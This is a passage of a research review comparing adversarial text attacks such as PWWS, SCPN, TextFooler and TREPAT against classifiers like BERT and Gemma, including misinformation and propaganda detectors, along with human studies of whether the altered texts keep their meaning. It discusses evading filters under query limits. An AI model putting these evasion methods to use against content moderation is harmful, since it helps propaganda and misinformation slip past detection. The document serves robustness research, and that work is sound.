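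However, some fact-checking texts are also longer than 40 words, and OpenAttack's fixed templates and lack of filters could reduce similarity on any text. A fairer test would run SCPN on each sentence of an article separately and join the results. Przybyła and colleagues did not try this.

### Should a paraphrase lose points for changing characters?

The character term penalises any paraphrase, however good. SCPN is designed to make changes like turning "Sadly, it fails." into "It fails, sadly." The meaning stays the same, but the change takes 12 edits in 16 characters, ignoring capitals. Character similarity is therefore 0.25, and the score can't be higher than that even if BLEURT gives a perfect 1.

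Przybyła and colleagues include edit distance because some attacks make changes that readers barely notice, such as writing "ca||" for "call", and edit distance is small for these changes. It also doesn't depend on a neural network's judgement of meaning, which can be wrong.

On the other hand, someone trying to get propaganda past a filter needs to preserve the message, not the spelling, and the filter never receives the original wording. The character term also fails to separate good paraphrases from bad ones. In the later study by Przybyła and colleagues, a language model rewrote the propaganda sentences to attack BERT. Its successful rewrites had the same character similarity as SCPN's, 0.46, but a higher semantic similarity, 0.54 compared with 0.36.

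Leaving out the character term seems better when comparing a word-level attack with a sentence-level one. PWWS would still score higher. If the score is just the share of labels changed times semantic similarity, PWWS gets about 0.50 on propaganda and SCPN 0.21, and on news articles they get 0.38 and 0.07. Przybyła and colleagues suggest weighting the terms differently for different kinds of text, but people would have to judge which changes are acceptable in order to choose the weights.

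### Are larger victims easier to fool?

Przybyła and colleagues report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT. This figure comes from one case, targeted fact checking, in which the best attack scored 0.52 against Gemma 7B and 0.41 against BERT. The results for the other tasks are mixed, and PWWS often gives a different answer from the best attack:

| Targeted score | Best attack: BERT | Best attack: Gemma 7B | PWWS: BERT | PWWS: Gemma 7B |
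|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Fact checking | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Rumours | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| News bias | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Gemma 7B was more vulnerable than BERT on three of the four tasks under the best attack, but on only one under PWWS. A tester who used PWWS alone would have concluded that Gemma, the larger model, was the safer choice for fact checking, even though BERT-Attack fooled Gemma more easily than it fooled BERT.

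The victim models differed in training as well as size. To save computing power, Przybyła and colleagues trained the Gemma models by adjusting only a small number of added weights and storing the rest at reduced precision. They did not train BERT this way, so the training method could explain some of the difference in results.

### Results on sentiment and on public models

Zeng and colleagues tested all 15 of OpenAttack's attacks on BERT, using 1,000 correctly classified sentences from SST-2 and allowing at most 500 queries per sentence. The table shows five of the attacks. Perplexity measures how poorly the language model GPT-2 predicts a text, so a lower figure suggests more fluent writing.

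| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Seconds per text | Semantic similarity | Edit distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 78% | 124.8 | 5.3 | 0.84 | 17.9 | 613 |
| SCPN | 68% | 11.0 | 3.6 | 0.56 | 55.6 | 432 |
| TextFooler | 90% | 130.5 | 5.8 | 0.87 | 14.1 | 621 |
| BERT-Attack | 87% | 51.9 | 2.4 | 0.86 | 4.2 | 796 |
| Genetic algorithm | 36% | 242.1 | 54.1 | 0.88 | 13.4 | 689 |

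PWWS again succeeded more often than SCPN and stayed closer to the original text. Its results are similar to those on BODEGA's propaganda sentences, where it changed 75% of BERT's labels with 132 queries. SCPN did much better on SST-2, at 68% compared with 47%, perhaps because losing one adjective in a paraphrase can change a whole review's sentiment.

The genetic algorithm succeeded on 36% of the sentences, but in BODEGA it changed 84% of BERT's labels on propaganda. The 500-query limit probably explains most of this difference, since the algorithm averaged 962 queries without a limit.

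PWWS made 11 times as many queries as SCPN but took only about one and a half times as long, because SCPN has to run its own networks to write the paraphrases. The number of queries matters more to an attacker facing a platform's limits, while running time matters more to a researcher testing their own model.

PWWS also had a higher success rate than SCPN in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) used these two attacks and four others on 20 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They took 100 texts from each of four sets of English film and product reviews. PWWS and TextFooler had the highest success rates of the six attacks. The average success rate was 52.70%, and individual models averaged between 30% and 78%.

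The paper also covers fine-tuning chains, in which a developer takes a published model and trains it further. Attack success rates rose after further training in all eight chains of BERT-type models, by an average of 16.84 percentage points. They fell in the two chains that used Electra, a model that learns by spotting replaced words. Texts that fooled the first model usually fooled the second too. The paper gives the share that did as 71.3% in its introduction and 78.57% in its results, and the share was above 60% for both PWWS and SCPN.

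These figures are hard to interpret because many of the models were not built to classify English reviews by sentiment. One detects hate speech, another detects harassment in Spanish tweets, and another classifies the sentiment of Japanese text. A hate-speech detector's labels don't indicate whether a film review is positive. The two largest rises, of more than 30 and 35 points, were in chains where the task changed, one from hate speech to Spanish harassment and the other from financial sentiment to environmental, social and governance topics. The apparent loss of robustness may therefore partly reflect a change in what the model was trained to do.

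All these comparisons use OpenAttack's code, so their agreement that PWWS usually succeeds more often is weaker evidence than three independent implementations would provide.

### Later attacks on BODEGA

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition based on BODEGA. The organisers gave participants the victim models and example texts, and asked them to fool the models with small changes to the texts. They added a fifth task on COVID-19 misinformation and a new victim, RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained version of BERT.

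Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, compared their entries with the older attacks. One entry replaces words with their neighbours in an embedding space and turns to TextFooler when that fails. The other is CLARE, an existing attack that can replace, insert or merge words, using a language model to choose ones that fit the context. These are the scores against BERT:

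| Task | PWWS | SCPN | Embedding swaps, then TextFooler | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fact checking | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Rumours | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.64 | not run |
| News bias | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.91 | not run |
| COVID-19 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

On the COVID-19 task, SCPN changed 82% of BERT's labels and PWWS changed 64%. SCPN also changed more of BERT's labels than PWWS in fact checking. In both tasks, the texts pair a claim with evidence.

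The newer attacks scored much higher than PWWS on every task. CLARE changed all of BERT's labels on fact checking, compared with 69% for PWWS. But CLARE was too slow for Lewoniewski and colleagues to run on the long texts, so its extra success may have required many more queries. They give no query counts for either attack.

Some of the improvement may also come from the scoring. On news articles, PWWS and the embedding swaps both left about 98% or 99% of the characters unchanged, but PWWS scored 0.47 for semantic similarity and the embedding swaps scored 0.92. Better synonyms alone probably don't explain such a large gap, and differences in how the programs split and rejoin the text could have contributed. Human annotators also judged that only 11% of the team's adversarial examples kept their meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores would lead one to expect.

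Lewoniewski and colleagues also modified BERT-Attack to rank words by how far the best substitute lowered the victim's confidence, rather than by the effect of blanking them out. This measure is PWWS's ΔP* without the saliency weight. In addition, they allowed more substitutes and used a genetic algorithm on texts whose labels hadn't yet changed. With these modifications, the attack changed 97% of BERT's fact-checking labels, up from 78%, but it isn't clear how much the new ranking helped.

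### Rewriting with a language model

TREPAT, a later attack by Przybyła and colleagues, paraphrases text as SCPN does, but uses a general language model. It splits a text into sentences or shorter fragments and prompts the model to rewrite each one, for instance in a more informal style. The simple version submits these rewrites directly to the classifier under attack. The full version breaks each rewrite into separate changes, such as "rise of" to "surge in", and tries them in different combinations. At each step, it uses the classifier's probabilities to choose the five most promising texts to keep.

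The test limited every attack to 50 queries per text, based on an estimate that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. SCPN was not in this test, but it needs only about 12 queries, so its earlier results can be compared with the new ones. The table shows the share of BERT's labels that each attack changed, with the score in brackets.

| Task | SCPN | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, simple | TREPAT, full |
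|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 47% (0.09) | 35% (0.23) | 56% (0.16) | 39% (0.23) |
| Fact checking | 90% (0.09) | 31% (0.23) | 64% (0.38) | 44% (0.33) |
| Rumours | 38% (0.01) | 5% (0.03) | 17% (0.10) | 14% (0.12) |
| News bias | 92% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) | 30% (0.26) | 19% (0.17) |

Simple TREPAT works much like SCPN and scored higher on all four tasks. On news articles, its successful attacks had a semantic similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.08 for SCPN, because it rewrites fragments and leaves the rest of the article in place. Paraphrasing can therefore work on long texts if done piece by piece. OLMo, which wrote the paraphrases, has only 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so a current model would probably write better ones.

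BERT-Attack failed on every news article because it blanks out each word before replacing any, which uses up the 50 allowed queries long before the end of an article. PWWS was not in the test, but it would fail for the same reason. It would also run out of queries on most propaganda sentences, since it normally needs about 132.

With a limit of 250 queries per text, BeamAttack became the best-performing attack. It is a word-replacement method that also keeps several altered texts at each step. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) tests it further on BODEGA's datasets. A limit of 250 queries would also be enough for PWWS on most propaganda sentences, but not on a typical rumour thread or news article.

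## Do the altered texts stay fluent and keep their meaning?

People usually give the altered texts their original label but often find them unnatural, and many of the individual changes alter the meaning. Ren and colleagues (PWWS) and Iyyer and colleagues (SCPN) each paid crowd workers to check their own attack and got fairly good results. Later researchers, who asked stricter questions, got much worse results.

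### The original test of PWWS

Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each of three victim models, they mixed 100 clean texts with their PWWS-altered versions. The workers classified each text and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified it. Each cell of the table gives the figure for clean texts first, then for altered ones.

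| Texts and victim | Victim's accuracy | Workers' accuracy | Machine-modified rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-CNN | 99% → 22% | 98% → 93% | 1.80 → 2.50 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 86% → 12% | 93% → 88% | 1.70 → 2.08 |
| AG's News, character-CNN | 81% → 69% | 63.9% → 58.0% | 2.62 → 2.89 |

On the film reviews, the victim models lost more than 70 points of accuracy and the workers lost 5, so most of the altered reviews must have kept their label. The workers' drop of 5 points on 100 texts could be chance in any one group, but accuracy fell in all three. Long reviews are an easy test, though, because a reader can rely on the unchanged words. The IMDB reviews averaged 326 words and PWWS replaced less than 4% of their words, so a reader could ignore every replacement and still know whether the reviewer liked the film.

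The news items are weaker evidence. The victim model still classified 69% of the altered ones correctly, so most of the attacks failed. The workers' accuracy also fell about half as much as the model's, and the gap between the two drops was far smaller than on the reviews.

Ren and colleagues use the 1-to-5 rating to measure similarity, but the workers judged a mix of texts without comparing each altered text with its original. They also rated clean news items higher than altered film reviews, so the rating partly reflects the kind of text. The test shows that readers can usually still classify a long review after PWWS alters it, but not whether the review keeps its meaning.

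### The original tests of SCPN

In the first of two tests by Iyyer and colleagues, three workers rated each of 100 paraphrases against its source sentence. With templates, 62.3% of the ratings judged the output a grammatical paraphrase, 19.3% an ungrammatical paraphrase and 18.3% not a paraphrase. The figures for plain back-translation were 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%, so controlling the grammar reduced quality only slightly. However, the sentences came from ParaNMT-50M, which also supplied SCPN's training data, and SCPN's filters had already removed the worst outputs.

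The second test measured validity. Three workers chose a label for each of 100 adversarial examples per dataset, and their choice matched the original label 77.1% of the time on SST and 77.7% on SICK. The figures for back-translation were 68.1% and 81.0%. The workers saw no clean sentences for comparison, so some mismatches may have occurred because they would have disagreed with the dataset's labels for the original sentences too.

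PWWS's 93% and SCPN's 77% don't show that PWWS is better at preserving labels, because the two were measured differently. The PWWS workers read long reviews with a few changed words, whereas the SCPN workers read single sentences that a network had rewritten. The SCPN sample contained only successful attacks, which are more likely to have changed the correct answer, while the PWWS sample included failures. SICK also has three labels instead of two.

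### Synonyms of the wrong sense

Most of PWWS's bad replacements are synonyms for a different sense of the original word. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example "I highly recommend it". PWWS can replace "recommend" with "commend", which fits, but it can also choose "urge" or "advocate", which are synonyms for "recommend" in the sense of pushing for something.

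Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS produced from AG's News in an attack on BERT. These contained 26,600 replaced words, or about six per text. Software identified the sense of each original word. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in that sense, while 75.4% matched a different sense of the word. Another 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb, which usually makes the sentence ungrammatical.

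The 75.4% figure is probably a little too high as a measure of the damage. Software sometimes misidentifies word senses, and some of WordNet's distinctions are so fine that a synonym from the wrong list still works. "I highly advocate it" is clumsy but still clearly positive. But Chiang and Lee point out that even a synonym of the right sense may not fit the words around it.

PWWS makes the problem worse by choosing the synonym that most lowers the probability of the true class, which is often a rare word or one that suggests another class. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) counted how often the removed words and their substitutes occurred in the AG's News training data. The median was 889 times for the removed words and 24 times for the substitutes. About 60% of the removed words were relatively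 more common in the true class than in any other, compared with 16% of the substitutes.

Ren and colleagues' published examples include some of these errors. PWWS made the classifier label a positive review as negative by changing "a great show" to "a big show". The saliency-order attack, which chooses synonyms by the same rule as PWWS, changed "sleep" to "quietus" and "nose" to "nozzle" in the review with the 1/10 rating. PWWS avoided such changes in that review only because it could stop after replacing the score.

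### What readers think of PWWS's changes

Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers judge single replacements instead of whole texts. They attacked BERT with PWWS and three other word-level attacks, then showed the workers 100 replacements from each attack as bare word pairs and another 100 within a short stretch of the text. The workers rated how much they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

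| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Workers rated PWWS almost as highly as TextFooler when they saw only the original word and its replacement, but its rating fell by more than a point when they also saw the context. Synonyms of the wrong sense would be expected to cause such a drop, because a pair like "recommend" and "urge" looks reasonable on its own but not in the sentence.

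From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimate how many successful attacks preserve the meaning completely. If a share q of replacements is acceptable and an attack changes i words, the chance that all of them are acceptable is about qⁱ. Averaging over attacks of every size gives

P(all acceptable) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change exactly i words. With q = 0.13, an attack that changes one word has a 13% chance of preserving the meaning, one that changes two has a 1.7% chance, and one that changes three has a 0.2% chance. The estimate for PWWS comes to slightly under 4%, and nearly all of that must come from attacks that change a single word.

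The formula wrongly treats replacements as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too generous, because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes even if each would pass alone. The result also depends on how the researchers word the question. In a trial run, many workers agreed that changing "good" to "bad" preserves the meaning, so the researchers added a note explaining that it isn't enough for both words to fit the context.

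In a much larger survey, PWWS's texts kept their label far more often than 4% of the time. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 people judge over 3,000 clean and altered texts of at most 50 words. The texts were reviews of films and services, and the altered ones came from nine word-level attacks in TextAttack, including PWWS but not SCPN.

| Measure | Clean | PWWS | TextFooler | CLARE |
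|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the correct label | 88.8% | 74.8% | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| Readers suspected a computer had altered the text | 21.4% | 65.5% | 61.5% | 55.9% |
| Clarity of meaning, from 1 to 4 | 3.44 | 2.26 | 2.72 | 2.88 |
| Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 | – | 2.09 | 2.47 | 1.7 |

PWWS ranked fifth of the nine attacks for how often readers labelled its texts correctly, and last for clarity. Readers chose the right label 14 percentage points less often for its texts than for unaltered ones, compared with 5 points for the film reviews in the original test. Text length may explain the larger drop, because a wrong word matters more in a text of 50 words than in one of 300.

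The low clarity rating is probably somewhat unfair to PWWS. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed readers equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, whereas PWWS usually changes about a tenth of the words in a short review. Readers found texts with more changes less clear and more suspicious, so typical PWWS output should seem clearer and less suspicious than the ratings suggest. The number of changes had no effect on whether readers chose the correct label, so the mix of texts doesn't bias the 74.8% figure.

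The estimates of 4% and 74.8% are compatible because they measure different things. A text can lose part of its meaning and keep its label, as when "My Little Pony" became "My Little Jigger" in a question that was still about the same general topic. The label matters more for testing a classifier, and by that standard PWWS does fairly well. But there is strong evidence that readers would not accept its changes as rewording.

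CLARE's results show that an altered text can be fluent without being valid. Its texts were clearer than those of PWWS and raised less suspicion, but readers gave them the right label only 55.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. CLARE picks words that fit the context, but a word can fit and still reverse the meaning, as "terrible" would in place of "wonderful".

### Independent tests of SCPN

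Unsuitable templates account for many of SCPN's failures. In another example from Iyyer and colleagues, a speaker asks for water, mentions dry lips and promises to try to tell the listener something. SCPN left out the promise when given a template with only two clauses. With a template for a fragment that opens with an interjection, it turned a sentence about preparing the Borg with Captain Picard's help into "oh, come on captain picard, the borg line for everything".

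*Neural Syntactic Preordering for Controlled Paraphrase Generation* (2020) repeated the three-point test of paraphrase quality to compare SCPN with a new system. The test used 100 sentences from ParaNMT-50M, with three paraphrases from each system and three judgements of each paraphrase.

| Judgement of SCPN's paraphrases | Original test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical paraphrase | 62.3% | 35.9% |
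| Ungrammatical paraphrase | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Not a paraphrase | 18.3% | 39.3% |

Part of the gap between the two tests probably comes from harder sentences or stricter judges in 2020. In that test, even a more modern network that didn't control syntax produced grammatical paraphrases only 45.1% of the time, well below the 65.0% for back-translation in the original 2018 test. But SCPN trailed the uncontrolled network by 9 points in 2020 and back-translation by only 3 points in 2018, so the later test also suggests that controlling syntax lowers the share of grammatical paraphrases by more than the original test indicated.

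These figures cover only the paraphrases that passed a filter for similarity in meaning, which rejected 40.6% of SCPN's output. If the rated sample is typical, about 36% of SCPN's full output was a paraphrase and about 21% was also grammatical. The latter is close to the 17.4% that judges accepted in Sun and colleagues' test of unfiltered SCPN paraphrases of ParaNMT sentences. OpenAttack runs SCPN without filters, so its users can expect roughly these lower rates.

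Some of the failures are easy to recognise. For example, a grower's claim to have been the first to use hydroponics became "where did i have the first tendency to use hydroponics?". Others read well enough to mislead, such as one where the original says not to use a container if its integrity is compromised, and SCPN's version says that the integrity *is* compromised.

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used 14 kinds of attack, including SCPN but not PWWS, to generate adversarial examples for several language-understanding tasks. They kept an example only if at least four of five annotators gave it the original label, and only about 10% of the examples qualified.

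The strict standard explains only part of the result. If every annotator had a 77% chance of choosing the original label for every text, as in SCPN's own validity test, about two thirds of the examples would get at least four of the five votes. Wang and colleagues also used automatic filters, including one that kept only examples that fooled all three of their victim models. These filters affected which texts the annotators saw, so the 10% doesn't directly measure SCPN's validity.

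### Can automatic measures replace readers?

Automatic measures are good at detecting unrelated words but poor at detecting the mistake PWWS typically makes, which is choosing a synonym of the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee tested this with word embeddings designed to put synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. They measured how well the similarity of two words separates synonyms of the right sense from other replacements, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.98 for antonyms and at least 0.90 for random words, but only 0.63 for synonyms of the wrong sense.

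Sentence-level similarity was a worse test of whether meaning was preserved. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news items and compared each new version with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that many attacks use to filter altered texts. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even with random common words, it mostly stayed above 0.80, and attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder's similarity score changes little when a few words are replaced, whatever the replacements are. The semantic similarity of 0.84 that Zeng and colleagues report for PWWS is therefore weak evidence that its texts keep their meaning.

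Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, found that both kinds of similarity rise with human approval. The two findings are compatible, because the replacements in their study ranged from near-synonyms to unrelated words, which similarity scores can be used to distinguish. Averages can still mislead. Of the four attacks they studied, BAE had the strictest limit on sentence similarity (0.936) but the lowest human ratings.

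Perplexity measures fluency without comparing a sentence to the original text, so a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning still gets a good score. This is why SCPN could do better on perplexity than PWWS in the same experiments even though its sentences were less similar to the originals.

Grammar checkers miss many errors too. LanguageTool, a free checker, found errors in 17.7% of Dyrmishi and colleagues' altered texts. Readers who compared altered texts with their originals reported new errors in 40.6% of them, and in 48.0% of the texts altered by PWWS. In Chiang and Lee's test, news items contained an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms, but LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per item.

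One of the survey's findings on grammar looks doubtful, because Dyrmishi and colleagues seem to have read the answers the wrong way round. They report that readers saw more errors in the texts they believed were human, and conclude that grammar doesn't explain suspicion. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" should mean that the reader saw no errors. Readers suspected 44.6% of the texts with a "yes" and 73.0% of those with a "no", which would mean that errors do arouse suspicion. This doesn't affect the figures for new errors, which come from a separate question that asked about errors directly.

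### Newer attacks and language models as judges

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used both GPT-4 and people as judges. Both preferred the paper's own attack, in which a language model helps choose the replacement words, to the older attacks in the comparison. This suggests that a model can help rank attacks, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would accept the same individual texts as a human reader, which a filter would need to do.

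Attacks published in 2026 can still rely on automatic scores alone. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) introduced GAversary, a genetic algorithm that picks replacements to fit the surrounding words. In the best case, GAversary lowered a victim model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE lowered it to 27.6%, but GAversary changed nearly twice as many words. Singh and colleagues measure preserved meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms. Their example changes "green grapes are very tasty" to "green apples are highly tasty", which is fluent and still positive but is about a different fruit.

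Attacks can give better results when their settings are tuned to preserve meaning. *PromptRobust* (2023) tuned its attacks this way, then had five volunteers compare a sample of 100 altered prompts for language models with the originals. The volunteers judged at least 85% acceptable for each kind of attack. This is only indirect evidence about PWWS and SCPN, partly because prompts are a different kind of text from reviews and news.

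### Tighter constraints, fewer successes

If many successes depend on bad replacements, banning those replacements should lower the success rate. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tried this with TextFooler in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They first asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether TextFooler's changes preserve meaning. The average was 3.28, close to "not sure". They also had people rate a genetic algorithm, but not PWWS or SCPN. They then raised TextFooler's minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98, and rejected any change that LanguageTool flagged. Hauser and colleagues made a milder change to PWWS, requiring a word similarity above 0.5 where PWWS normally has no similarity limit. All the attacked models in the table are BERT models.

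| Attack | Data | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS, milder limit | AG's News | 65.0% | 16.4% |
| PWWS, milder limit | Yelp | 92.2% | 33.3% |
| TextFooler, strict limits | IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| TextFooler, strict limits | Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| TextFooler, strict limits | MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The strict version of TextFooler produced better texts. Ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4 ("agree"). When judges tried to tell altered reviews from real ones, their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

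The limit on word similarity accounts for most of the fall in success. The strict attack succeeded on 74.6% of the Yelp reviews without that limit, 22.9% without the sentence limit, and 5.8% without the grammar check.

These lower rates don't measure how many valid attacks exist, because the limits also block some good replacements. Hauser and colleagues found that readers accept some words well below a similarity of 0.9. The limits restrict PWWS especially, because each replacement must now be both a WordNet synonym and a near neighbour in the embedding space, and few words are both.

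Bad replacements also pass the filters. Chiang and Lee noticed that the strict TextFooler often just changes the form of a word, because different forms of a word have very similar embeddings and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. Morris and colleagues report that the strict attack introduced no grammatical errors, but they measured this with the same checker that had filtered the texts.

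Even so, some of the remaining examples are real failures of the victim model. In one, BERT changed its prediction from negative to positive when "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack" became "Skip the films". The new text is grammatical and expresses the same opinion.

### Does an attacker need good prose?

These standards may be higher than some real attackers need. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes an illegal PDF and alters the text to avoid detection. The readers know about the changes and don't mind as long as they can follow the content. But someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar.

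Dyrmishi and colleagues agree that the right standard depends on the situation, but they argue that awkward text fails whenever it has to persuade a person. A phishing email in strange English may make its target suspicious, and hate speech doesn't serve its purpose if nobody recognises it as hateful. They conclude that current attacks are impractical against systems in which people read the output.

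This conclusion seems too strong for PWWS. The people in the survey knew that a program had altered some of the texts and were asked to look for signs of it. Someone scrolling through posts hasn't been told to look and is used to bad writing, so an ordinary reader would probably suspect well under 65.5% of the altered texts. An attacker can also read the successful versions and post only the good ones. If 4% of PWWS's successes preserve the meaning completely, an attacker with 100 of them would have about four to use.

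A tester usually can't do this, because an automatic evaluation counts every changed prediction across hundreds or thousands of texts. Accepting clumsy wording doesn't solve the problem of invalid examples either. A spammer can accept it, but if the altered message no longer advertises anything, the filter should let it through.

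## What does it show when a classifier or a defence survives these attacks?

Surviving an attack shows that one search found no text that fools the model, which is much weaker than showing that no such text exists. The model might be robust, or PWWS might have missed a combination of synonyms that would have worked. A successful attack that keeps the meaning intact is more conclusive, because it proves that the model makes a mistake.

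### Accuracy under attack is an upper bound

Let S(x) be the search space for a text x, together with x itself. A model F is robust on x if it gives the true label y to every text in S(x). An attack submits only some of these texts and ends with one of them, A(x). If F is right about everything in S(x), it must be right about A(x). Every text on which F is robust therefore survives the attack, and over a whole test set

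share with F(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x) ≤ share with F(A(x)) = y

The tester wants to know the worst-case accuracy, on the left-hand side, but measures the accuracy under attack, on the right-hand side.

Suppose a model classifies ten short reviews correctly and PWWS fools it on four of them. Its accuracy under attack is 60%. If the tester then tries every permitted combination of synonyms and fools the model on three of the other six, the worst-case accuracy is 30%.

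The comparison on AG's News by Lee and colleagues is a real example of this. Their success rates imply that BERT classified roughly 470 of the 500 texts correctly before any attack. PWWS succeeded on 267 of these, which leaves an accuracy of about 40%. Their Bayesian search succeeded on another 101 where PWWS had failed, so the worst-case accuracy is at most about 20%.

With fixed templates, SCPN produces at most ten versions of a text, and the victim model classifies all of them, so the result is the exact worst case for those versions. It is only an upper bound on the model's robustness to all possible rearrangements of the sentence.

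The inequality covers every text in the search space, including those whose meaning has changed, so a model's accuracy on valid texts may be higher than its worst-case accuracy.

### Training on the attacks' own output

Adversarial training in its full form looks for the weights θ that minimise the error on the worst version of each training text:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

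L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is, and E is the average over the training data. PWWS can only approximate the inner maximum, so the model learns to resist the worst text PWWS finds, which may not be the worst possible. The search also has to run again as the weights change. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that this takes 8 to 10 times the computation of normal training, and that PWWS takes 0.57 seconds on average to generate one example. At that speed, generating one example for each of the 120,000 training texts in AG's News would take 19 hours, and full adversarial training needs a new set in every pass through the data.

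A cheaper method is to generate the examples once, add them to the training data and retrain. Iyyer and colleagues did this with SCPN's paraphrases of the training sentences:

| Training data | SST: accuracy | SST: broken by SCPN | SICK: accuracy | SICK: broken by SCPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.1% | 41.8% | 82.1% | 33.8% |
| With SCPN's paraphrases | 83.0% | 31.4% | 82.7% | 19.8% |

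The share of broken examples fell by a quarter on SST and by about two fifths on SICK, and accuracy on the original test sets barely changed. Training on back-translations was less useful. It reduced the share of examples broken by back-translation from 20.4% to 11.2% on SICK, but only from 20.2% to 20.0% on SST.

The training paraphrases used the same templates as the attack, so the experiment shows robustness only to those templates, as Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter test would train on paraphrases from ten of the twenty templates and attack with the other ten.

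Ren and colleagues added up to 4,000 PWWS examples to the 25,000 IMDB training reviews and retrained their word-CNN. Accuracy rose on the original test set, and accuracy on adversarial texts kept rising as they added more examples. How much the gain on adversarial texts shows about robustness depends on which adversarial texts they tested.

### Reusing old adversarial texts

In a static evaluation, the tester attacks one model, saves the texts that fooled it, and gives the same texts to other models. The alternative is to run the attack afresh on every model. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, list the original PWWS paper among those that used static evaluation. They had to email some authors to find out which method they had used. (They call a fresh attack "targeted", meaning that it targets the model being tested, not that it aims for a particular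 wrong label.)

To compare the two methods, Si and colleagues attacked BERT and RoBERTa with PWWS and saved the results. They then trained each model twice more on the same data with no defence, changing only the random seed (the number that determines random choices during training).

| Model | SST-2: old texts | SST-2: fresh attack | IMDB: old texts | IMDB: fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 19.2% | 19.2% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
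| BERT, second seed | 45.0% | 18.7% | 69.9% | 25.6% |
| BERT, third seed | 45.6% | 20.3% | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| RoBERTa, original | 25.5% | 25.5% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| RoBERTa, second seed | 50.5% | 31.0% | 65.6% | 27.5% |
| RoBERTa, third seed | 50.7% | 32.1% | 73.4% | 17.2% |

Retraining BERT with a new random seed seems to raise its accuracy on the old adversarial IMDB texts by more than 40 points, but a fresh attack shows that the new model is about as fragile as the old one. PWWS chose the word substitutions in those texts to fool the old model's weights. Any defence that involves retraining would get the same boost even if it didn't make the model more robust, so the improvement that Ren and colleagues report may be partly or even mostly an effect of retraining.

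Static evaluation is much less of a problem for SCPN because its paraphrases don't depend on the victim model. The bias appears only if the tester saves just the paraphrases that fooled an earlier model.

Si and colleagues also trained models on PWWS examples and then ran new attacks on them. In the last row of the table, they combined this training with mixup, which creates extra training examples by taking a weighted average of the model's internal representations of two texts and the same weighted average of their labels. The row gives the better of two versions.

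| Accuracy under a fresh PWWS attack | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, IMDB | RoBERTa, SST-2 | RoBERTa, IMDB | RoBERTa, AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.8% | 24.2% | 28.4% | 28.1% | 47.5% |
| With PWWS examples | 27.2% | 25.8% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 67.0% |
| With PWWS examples and mixup | 38.8% | 60.9% | 41.9% | 55.1% | 70.0% |

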